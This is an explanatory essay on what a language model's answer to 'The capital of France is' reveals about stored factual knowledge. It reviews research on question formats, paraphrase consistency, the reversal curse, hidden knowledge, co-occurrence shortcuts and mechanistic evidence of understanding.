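Facts carried over much better from formats where the model produces the answer itself than from formats where it only chooses or judges an answer. When a fact was available in a format of the first kind, it was on time in the other formats in 40% to 90% of cases, excluding the true-or-false format. For the second kind, the rate was 3% to 42%. Sentence completion was the best starting point, with rates of 62% to 94%. If a model completes a sentence with "Paris", a developer can therefore expect it to do fairly well on other questions about the same fact, but a correct multiple-choice answer is weak evidence that the model could name the city without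 being shown options.

This asymmetry has a simpler explanation than separate storage. As Elhelo and colleagues point out, choosing Paris from four cities takes less knowledge than producing it, so a weakly stored fact could be enough to choose the answer but not to produce it. The bar for handling a format is also low. If only a quarter of the facts are available in a format when the model reaches that bar, and the model keeps getting better at the format afterwards, many other facts will become available late even if they all come from one store. Sentence completion is also a strict test, and at the threshold of 0.8 the smaller model never reached the bar for it.

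A second test deals with some of these objections. The researchers split the log-probability of each right answer into parts:

ln p = average + effect of the fact + effect of the format + interaction + noise

In the simplest case, a single store would make some facts and some formats harder than others, but the interaction between fact and format would be zero. The measured interaction was significantly different from zero at every checkpoint, and it accounted for 4% of the variation at the first checkpoint and 23% in the finished assistant. However, a single store would also produce some interaction, because a log-probability can't rise above zero and a well-known fact therefore gains less from an easy format than an obscure one does.

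### Switching off one fact in one format

To look for separate storage directly, Elhelo and colleagues searched inside four finished models from the OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. For each fact and format, a program looked for a small set of attention heads and neurons that met three conditions. For the open question about France, they were:

1. Switching the set off makes the model fail the question.
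2. When meaningless letters replace the word "France", so that the model can't know which country is meant, restoring the set's original activity brings the answer "Paris" back.
3. Neither step has much effect on open questions about other countries, or on questions about France in other formats.

The program found such sets for all the relations and models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, with facts about official languages, switching off a set lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on other facts and in other formats changed by 8% at most. Restoring the activity recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. The researchers measured these effects on phrasings that the program had not used in its search.

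At first, the sets of neurons for one fact could not overlap. Without this rule, the sets for two formats still shared only about 5% of their neurons, compared with 0.4% for sets picked at random from the same layers.

The results don't fit a single store with a separate reading mechanism for each question format. Switching off the store would have removed the fact in every format, and switching off one format's reading mechanism would have removed every fact in that format, but neither happened.

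The experiment is good evidence that some parts of a model matter for one fact in one format. It is weaker evidence that the formats share no parts, because the program was rewarded for not affecting the other formats, which steered it away from any shared parts. Elhelo and colleagues say that they didn't count how many sets of parameters store the same fact, and that parameters outside a set may contribute to the answer. They used only facts that the models got right in every format, so the findings describe facts the models knew well. They also didn't run the search on the Olmo 3 checkpoints, so nobody knows when in training the separation develops.

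### Paraphrases

A model's answer can also change with the wording of a question, even when the format stays the same. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. Two of them are "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", which a model should complete with the same television network. They tested BERT and similar models, and made the task easier by limiting the choices to answers that occur for each relation.

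The larger standard BERT model gave the same answer to two wordings of a question 61.1% of the time. It got 48.1% of the facts right with the standard wording, 65.7% with at least one wording and 29.5% with all of them. A developer could therefore have reported that the model knew less than a third of the facts or almost two thirds, depending on which wordings it had to get right. Consistency alone doesn't show knowledge, because a program that always gives the most common answer for a relation is perfectly consistent, and it was right 23.1% of the time.

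Models seem to answer reworded questions more consistently as they train on more data. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) compared RoBERTa models trained on between 1 million and about 30 billion tokens, and both accuracy and consistency rose with every increase. Although the questions tested reasoning and the models were first trained further on the task, an early checkpoint is probably more sensitive to wording than a late one.

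Newer models have the same weakness. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several checked paraphrases of each question and always took the most probable answer. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but many individual answers changed. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote over all the wordings, yet the result changed for 13.9% of the questions. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and a refusal to answer, which the researchers counted as different results. Across all models and tests, the share of changed results reached 23%. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were more consistent, but neither size nor reasoning removed the problem.

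Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) seem to disagree in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, where they found no significant effect of phrasing in any of 104 comparisons. But they compared the overall distribution of scores for two phrasings, which can stay the same while many single answers change in opposite directions. One phrasing may be enough for a developer with a large set of questions, but it isn't enough for a developer with a single prompt about France.

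### "A is B" without "B is A"

Models have more trouble with a reversed fact than with a reworded one. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model could give the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it could give the description from the name 50.0% of the time, but never the name from the description.

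When the name had come first in training, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random one from the same set, so a scoring rule that detects partial progress would not have found any. Models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, though, so they could follow the logic.

The evidence from real facts is less direct. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent and asked for the child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they didn't know how often each order appeared in the training text.

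The likely cause is that a sentence of the form "A is B" trains the model to predict B from text that contains A, but not to predict A from B (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, 2026). *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this with controlled experiments. Its models handled inverse relations without trouble, and they did almost equally well in both directions when their training text contained both orders.

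Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. They proposed also training on every text backwards, with names kept intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added statements that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", without using any reversed text. A model with a billion parameters then correctly answered up to 50% of reversed questions, compared with almost none before.

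A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may still not have connected the two forms. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to fill in missing parts of invented facts about celebrities. The model then answered 45.0% of the reversed questions correctly, compared with 0% when the training never hid the name. Its internal states for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, and a simple classifier could not tell such a pair from two unrelated facts. The researchers conclude that the model had probably stored the reverse as a second entry, although they tested only for linear connections between the two.

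Calderon and colleagues found a milder failure with real facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts that GPT-5 had stored, by their definition, it could recall 82.9% when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. So the models could recognize answers that they failed to produce. In the GPT-3 experiment, by contrast, the right name had no advantage. The results may differ because real facts usually appear in both orders somewhere in the training text.

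Sentences that link France and Paris are very common in both orders, so a model that can complete "The capital of France is" can probably complete "Paris is the capital of" too. A developer who tests rarer facts should ask in both directions and treat the results as separate measurements.

### Right answers that never appear

A model may also contain information about the right answer that its output doesn't show in any wording. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question in pairs:

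knowledge = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of an answer, or from its internal state. For the internal score, the researchers trained a simple classifier to judge from that state whether an answer is right. If the classifier ranks the answers better than any score based on the output, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

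One of the questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. There were two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012, and its probabilities ranked the right answer higher in only three of the eight pairs. The classifier ranked all eight correctly.

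The study covered about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the internal score measured 40% more knowledge than the best score based on the output. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in those 1,000 samples.

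As with the tuned prompts for BERT, some of this knowledge could have come from the practice questions used to train the classifier. Gekhman and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the test facts out of the practice set and choosing relations that are hard to guess, such as a book's author. They used only one wording of each question, so another wording might have brought out some of the hidden answers.

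### Stored facts that the model fails to recall

Calderon and colleagues tried to distinguish missing facts from failures of recall without looking inside the model. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the answer. If the model could finish the statement, or answer a question placed after the same passage, they counted the fact as stored. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four separate questions correctly, two in each direction.

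Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this definition, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts when they answered directly. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. It could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most visited.

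Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A model counts as having stored a fact if it has one success out of two, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it has four out of four. A passage of about 100 words may also help the model guess. The researchers removed facts that seemed easy to guess, but a stricter test of storage would have made the gap smaller.

The explanation also fits large models better than small ones. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85% of the facts, while the version with 27 billion failed to store 23%. These are finished models, but an early checkpoint has also had little chance to store rare facts. If it gets one wrong, the fact is more likely to be missing than it would be in a finished leading model.

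Many of the failures disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. In models designed to reason, this gave access to 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and to a much smaller share of those that were not stored. This is surprising for questions with only one step, such as where a band first played.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why reasoning helps a model recall facts. The first is that it gives the model extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was still higher than without reasoning, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length mattered. The second reason is that recalling related facts helps the model find the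 answer. For example, the model could name the tenth king of Nepal when it listed the earlier kings first.

Recalling related facts can also mislead a model. On the first set of questions, reasoning that contained only correct facts led to the right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was false. Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when comparing attempts at the same question. Models don't automatically reason in the most useful way. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), further training can teach them to recall more.

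Experiments by Elhelo and colleagues suggest how reasoning might help a model get around a failure in one format. They tested Gemma 2 9B on facts about landmarks. Switching off the parts of the model for the format in use lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but only by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the parts for another format lowered accuracy more when the model reasoned than when it answered directly. The model may therefore use several stored versions of a fact when it reasons.

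### What a failed France prompt shows

If a checkpoint doesn't complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the model may not have learned the fact, or it may have learned the fact but produce it only with a different wording, format or context.

Base models usually don't reason before they answer, but a developer can still try other ways to elicit the fact. The simplest is to measure the probability of "Paris" under several phrasings of the question. Another, which suits a base model well, is to borrow the storage test of Calderon and colleagues and give the checkpoint the start of a passage about France that stops just before the name of the capital. The passage must not mention Paris earlier, and the same passage about another country should not also lead to "Paris".

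Multiple-choice questions are less useful early in training. Olmo 3 could complete sentences at step 70,000 but couldn't use the multiple-choice format until step 99,000, so a wrong choice before then may be due to the format and not to ignorance of France's capital. Later in training, if the model chooses the right answer but fails to complete the sentence, that suggests it has some knowledge of the capital but can't yet produce it reliably.

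If no phrasing, passage or format elicits a fact, the model probably hasn't learned it. This isn't certain, because a model can fail to produce the correct answer in 1,000 attempts and still rank it first internally. Such a hidden answer is unlikely for the fact about France, because that fact is so common in text and hidden answers mostly concern obscure facts.

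## What a right answer says about understanding

When a checkpoint completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", it shows only that "Paris" was the most probable token after those five words. This doesn't establish that the model knows the capital of France or understands what a capital is. Whether it knows the fact depends on what else could have produced the same answer, which a developer can test with further questions. Whether it understands anything also depends on what "understand" means, which is disputed.

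### Remembering a sentence and knowing a fact

Zucchet and colleagues define knowledge as information a model has stored about its training text independently of the form in which it appeared. A model that can only reproduce the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has memorized it, whereas one that knows the fact can use it in other contexts. Their biography tests check for knowledge by using unseen sentence patterns.

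"Paris" is the right answer to many questions about France, so a model can get them right without distinguishing between them. The invented people avoid this problem because their answers differ. James Frida Zhu, for example, comes from Shanghai and lives in Cairo, so a model that had only learned which cities go with Zhu's name couldn't tell which city answers which question.

Many researchers follow LAMA and count a fact as known if the model completes one sentence correctly. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared this practice with five definitions from philosophy. The strictest, based on Crispin Sartwell's work, requires a model to believe the fact and everything that follows from it, and nothing that contradicts it. A model doesn't meet this definition if it names Berlin as the capital of Germany in one sentence and Hamburg in a reworded one. No person believes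 everything that follows from their beliefs, so a looser definition, based on J. L. Austin's work, requires only the relevant consequences, and only with high probability.

Two other definitions concern how the model arrived at the answer: one requires a justification, and the other requires that the answer come from aiming at the truth rather than from luck. The fifth treats knowledge as too basic to define, and on its most permissive reading a model knows whatever it writes. When Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions. But apart from that permissive reading, a single correct completion isn't enough to show knowledge under any of the five, because it could be a lucky guess.

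### Other explanations for "Paris"

A model that doesn't know the fact could still answer "Paris" for any of these reasons:

- It has stored the string "The capital of France is Paris" and continues it.
- It has learned that "Paris" often appears near "France", and it ignores the word "capital".
- It favors famous cities after "The capital of", whichever country follows.
- It copies a pattern from the prompt, such as a solved example with the answer "Paris".

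Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tested versions of the first three explanations on 32 models that fill in blanks, as BERT does. They counted how often names and phrases appeared in the training text, then estimated how much each count affected the models' predictions. For the second explanation, they also used sentences that change the relation, such as "Paris is not the capital of". A model that attends to the relation should stop answering "France", but in one of their examples a model still did.

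For the smaller standard BERT model, a stored sentence raised the chance of the matching prediction by about 3 percentage points. Being the most common answer for a sentence pattern raised it by 12 points, and being the answer that most often appears with the subject raised it by 19. Capitals were an extreme case, where the same two effects averaged only 0.4 and 58 points across 25 versions of BERT. On capitals, these models relied heavily on which names appear together and hardly followed a general preference.

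The estimates assume that the researchers have accounted for everything that affects both the word counts and the predictions, and they say this assumption can't be tested. In their prompts, they also gave the city and asked for the country, so the results apply only indirectly to a prompt that starts from France.

The researchers trained one of the models, a RoBERTa, themselves and saved it after each of 83 passes over the same text. The effect of stored sentences stayed near zero for about 30 passes and then grew to 5 points. Large models usually see most of their text far fewer times, so stored sentences may matter less for them, unless the sentences are as common as the one about Paris.

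Word counts alone can answer many factual questions. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, wrote a program that picks the answer found most often in the same documents as the subject. When its choices were limited to words that correctly answer some question about the same relation, it got about 60% of LAMA's facts right, as many as GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. This doesn't show that GPT-J works by counting, since true facts also tend to involve names that appear together. The model's mistakes are better evidence of counting, because in 38% of them it gave a word that appears with the subject more often than the right answer does. For example, it named Google as the owner of Bell Labs instead of Nokia.

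A model's preference for an answer can also come from the sentence pattern. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) describes an experiment that hid the subject, leaving prompts such as "[blank] was born in [blank]". In more than half of the relations, the predictions without a subject correlated above 0.6 with the predictions for real subjects.

A model can also guess the answer from the subject's name. It may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored her birthplace or because the name sounds Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,209 facts that other researchers had used to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The model got all of them right, but it probably relied on cues of this kind for 510 of them, and 365 were about subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorized the facts.

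### How much one answer should change a belief

Bayes' rule describes how strongly an answer supports one explanation over the others:

P(explanation given answer) = P(explanation) × P(answer given explanation) ÷ P(answer)

P(answer) is the sum of P(explanation) × P(answer given explanation) over all explanations. The bare prompt "The capital of France is" contains no answer to copy, which leaves four explanations, including knowledge. Suppose a developer at first considers these four equally likely to explain how the model answers questions about capitals in general. The figures below are invented.

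| Explanation | Belief at first | Chance of "Paris" | Belief after "Paris" | Chance of "Ottawa" | Belief after "Ottawa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows which capital belongs to which country | 25% | 0.95 | 26% | 0.70 | 78% |
| Continues stored sentences | 25% | 0.95 | 26% | 0.10 | 11% |
| Picks the city that appears most with the country | 25% | 0.90 | 25% | 0.10 | 10% |
| Favors famous cities | 25% | 0.80 | 22% | 0.01 | 1% |

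The answer "Paris" raises belief in the knowledge explanation by only one point, because every explanation predicts that answer. The explanations predict different results for the second question, which uses an unusual wording: "The Canadian government has its seat in the city of". A stored sentence about the capital of Canada doesn't fit this wording, and a model that relies on word counts would probably answer "Toronto". In a made-up illustration of this problem, Kang and Choi give "Canada" and "Toronto" 246 shared appearances, and "Canada" and "Ottawa" 19.

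The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely an answer is if the model has the knowledge than if it relies on word counts. "Paris" is only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, times as likely, but "Ottawa" is 0.70 ÷ 0.10, or 7, times as likely. If the model had not answered "Ottawa", the belief that it has the knowledge would have fallen to 10%.

The calculation assumes that only one explanation is correct, but a real model may use a stored sentence for one country and word counts for another. It also leaves out explanations that the developer hasn't thought of. But it shows why repeating the France prompt at the next checkpoint adds so little evidence, because the same explanations predict the same answer again.

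### Questions that separate the explanations

A developer can build a set of questions around France so that each right answer counts against a particular explanation:

| Test | Prompt | Right answer | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | "The French government has its seat in the city of" | Paris | A stored sentence |
| Reversal | "Paris is the capital of" | France | A link that works only from France to Paris |
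| Other countries | "The capital of Peru is" | Lima | A preference for famous cities |
| Capital that isn't the largest city | "The capital of Australia is" | Canberra | Picking the city that appears most with the country |
| Location | "Paris lies in the part of France called the" | North | A fact with no connection to other facts about Paris |
| Two steps | "The capital of the country that contains Carcassonne is" | Paris | A link that needs the word "France" |
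| Irrelevant city | "Anna comes from Lyon. The capital of France is" | Paris | Copying from the prompt |
| Counterfactual | "In this novel, France has moved its capital to Lyon. In the novel, the capital of France is" | Lyon | Answering "Paris" whatever the prompt says |

The last two tests only work as a pair, because a model that copies will answer "Lyon" both times and one with a fixed link will answer "Paris" both times. A question about location is worth including because the 20-layer nanochat model named Paris correctly but then put it in the south of France.

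Some tests are stronger than others. A model that has learned "The capital of France is Paris" may correctly say which country Paris is the capital of only because it has also memorized "Paris is the capital of France", which is a common sentence. A two-step question needs a starting point that doesn't suggest the answer by itself. Elhelo and colleagues give the example of asking for the capital of the country that contains Bourg-la-Reine, but Bourg-la-Reine is a suburb of Paris, so a model could answer from that association without working out the country. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, since a model can know a fact in one format or direction and fail in another.

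In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) show how much a direct question can miss. They further trained three existing models on text about made-up countries, their capitals and an animal each capital is famous for. One version of the text stated the facts directly in ten wordings. Another only implied them, for instance by assigning a color to each of several cities and then stating the color of the country's capital.

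| Training text | Direct question | Multiple choice | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statements | 100% | 43–58% | 35–39% |
| Indirect statements | 95–100% | 99–100% | 81–93% |

The direct question was something like "Which animal is Copperton famous for?", and the two-step question asked which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. After training on direct statements, the models answered every direct question correctly but failed most of the two-step questions. The same models could combine two facts after training on the indirect text, so the failures weren't simply due to an inability to combine facts.

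Zhang and colleagues also compared the probability the models assigned to the right city after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". After training on direct statements, the two probabilities were almost equal, so the models had linked the two names without learning that one was the capital of the other. But these models trained briefly on a small, artificial text, and a model that reads about France in millions of different contexts has much more opportunity to learn how France and its capital are related.

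*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) describes a precedent for the counterfactual test. The researchers told models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. They used every combination of 248 countries and wrong capitals. Models gave the true capital more often when the country was common in the training text, and larger models gave it more often than smaller ones. Answering "London" isn't clearly a mistake, because the prompt leaves open whether to accept the false statement. This is why the prompt in the table asks explicitly about the novel.

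### Understanding as reliable use

If a model passes such tests for many countries, some would say that it understands what a capital is. Austin's definition lends some support to this view, since it treats knowledge as the ability to say correct and relevant things about a subject. Teachers judge students in much the same way, by their answers. The Bayesian example also supports this approach, because each varied test the model passes lowers the probability of explanations that predicted it would fail. A shortcut elaborate enough to pass every test may no longer count as a shortcut.

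The training text is so large that a question that seems new to the developer may already appear in it. Developers can address this by making up situations that no text contains. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google DeepMind, describes such a test in the Quanta Magazine interview *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?* (2024). Colors have standard numerical codes, which a model may have memorized. Pavlick's group shifted all the codes, so that "yellow" had the code for green and so on, and then asked a model for the codes of other colors. The model mostly gave correctly shifted codes, which suggests that it had learned how colors relate to each other.

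The objection that consistent behavior can have the wrong cause is harder to answer. Saynova and colleagues asked models about invented people with computer-generated names, about whom the models could not have memorized anything. They collected more than 8,000 cases in which GPT-2 XL still gave a confident answer, meaning one among its top three predictions for at least five wordings of the question. So a model can answer consistently across wordings just because a name sounds Korean. Defenders of the behavioral view can rightly reply that asking about invented people is itself a behavioral test, and that it exposed the shortcut. But the researchers had to suspect this shortcut before they could design the test.

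### Evidence from inside the model

Pavlick thinks that meaning requires a concept, and that researchers should be able to find that concept inside the network. The internal pattern they find has to help cause the right answers, not just accompany them, so that changing the pattern changes the answers in a predictable way.

In a talk, Pavlick (2024) contrasted two ways a model could name Warsaw as the capital of Poland. It could rely on associations between "Warsaw" and phrases such as "capital of Poland", or it could apply an abstract function that also gives Paris for France. In the second case, the same component should find the capital for every country.

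Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found what may be a shared step for naming capitals in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. When the model answers a question about a capital, a feed-forward part in one of the later layers adds a vector, or list of numbers, to the model's internal state, which moves its prediction from the country to its capital. Adding the same vector while the model is processing another country can produce that country's capital. The model could have stored every pair separately, as Pavlick points out in the interview, so a shared step is evidence of something more general.

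Merullo and colleagues conclude only that models sometimes use such a step, so a model may not answer every question about a capital this way. Their evidence comes from simple tasks, such as naming capital cities, putting words in capital letters and forming the past tense.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar vector in GPT-J. The model normally continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but when the vector is added, it writes about Amsterdam. Converted directly into words, the vector yields Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, so part of its effect may be to favor capitals in general. But Amsterdam isn't on that list, so the model probably combined the vector with the country in the prompt. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* suggests that subtracting the representation of Greece from that of Athens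 may give the same kind of vector.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the best-known study of a two-step question, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They replaced parts of the network with units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced which features contributed to the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

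The researchers then tested this account on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". A stored link between Dallas and Austin would not explain this result, but Lindsey and colleagues found that the model also had such a shortcut, which worked alongside the two steps. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. They studied a finished assistant, so their results don't show when in training the two steps develop.

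A skeptic could still object that a pocket calculator also has internal steps that play a causal role, and we don't say it understands. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, agree that findings about mechanisms aren't enough to settle the question. They argue that researchers must combine these findings with a theory of what understanding is, and that it then becomes hard to maintain that models only imitate language. Because models, unlike people, use many different mechanisms in parallel, they recommend comparing the two kinds of understanding instead of asking only whether models understand. The coexisting shortcut in the Dallas example fits their description of parallel mechanisms.

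### Potemkin understanding

Language models may need to be checked for internal evidence of understanding, even though people pass exams without anybody inspecting their brains, because a test that is valid for people might not be valid for models. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few good questions are enough to find it.

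In their terms, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. A set of questions S is a keystone if

any human interpretation f that agrees with f* on S is equal to f*

A model may interpret a concept in a way no human would. It can then agree with the correct interpretation, f*, on every question in the set S and still be wrong elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

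One study tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still gave wrong answers about 28% of the time when recognizing examples, and failed 40% of the time both when writing new examples and when editing existing ones. The study reports the recognition result as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't.

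One objection is that a definition is a poor test of understanding, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required correct answers to several recognition questions, but this improved the results only modestly. Their standard for success was strict, however. A model had to answer ten further questions correctly, and a model that answers 90% of questions correctly would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

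Another objection is that people might fail the same tasks. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that they say nobody who understood the concept would make, but they give no error rates for people. This makes it hard to judge how unusual 28% is, especially when the task is to spot psychological biases in online forum posts. Writing a poem also takes skill, not only understanding.

The researchers avoided some of these problems by testing consistency. They asked each model to write either an example of a concept or something that wasn't an example, and later asked it which of the two it had written. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, but o3-mini, a model designed to reason before answering, scored 0.03. This inconsistency therefore isn't inherent to language models. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, so its rates don't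 describe newer ones.

The argument shows that developers can't assume an exam for people is valid for a model. A set of questions could still be valid for models if it ruled out the ways they go wrong, and finding those ways depends partly on research into models' mechanisms. The questions around France are a small attempt at such a test, because they target shortcuts that researchers have observed in models.

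### Why France is a weak test

The France prompt tests only a single fact, which is not a concept in Mancoridis and colleagues' sense because it contains no general rule. "Capital" is a concept, and a model that names Paris may still be unable to say whether a country can move its capital or why Sydney isn't one.

Asking for the capital of France is a weak test even of how the model recalls the fact, because every shortcut also leads to "Paris". Harder questions are somewhat less informative too, because quizzes and travel guides discuss Paris in almost every form a developer could think of.

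The same set of questions is more informative for a country like Turkey, whose capital is less famous than its largest city. If a checkpoint answers "Paris" for France but "Istanbul" for Turkey, it may still be giving the city that appeared most often with the country's name in its training data. That explanation becomes much less likely if a later checkpoint answers "Ankara" in several wordings, and also when the prompt mentions only a Turkish city such as Izmir.
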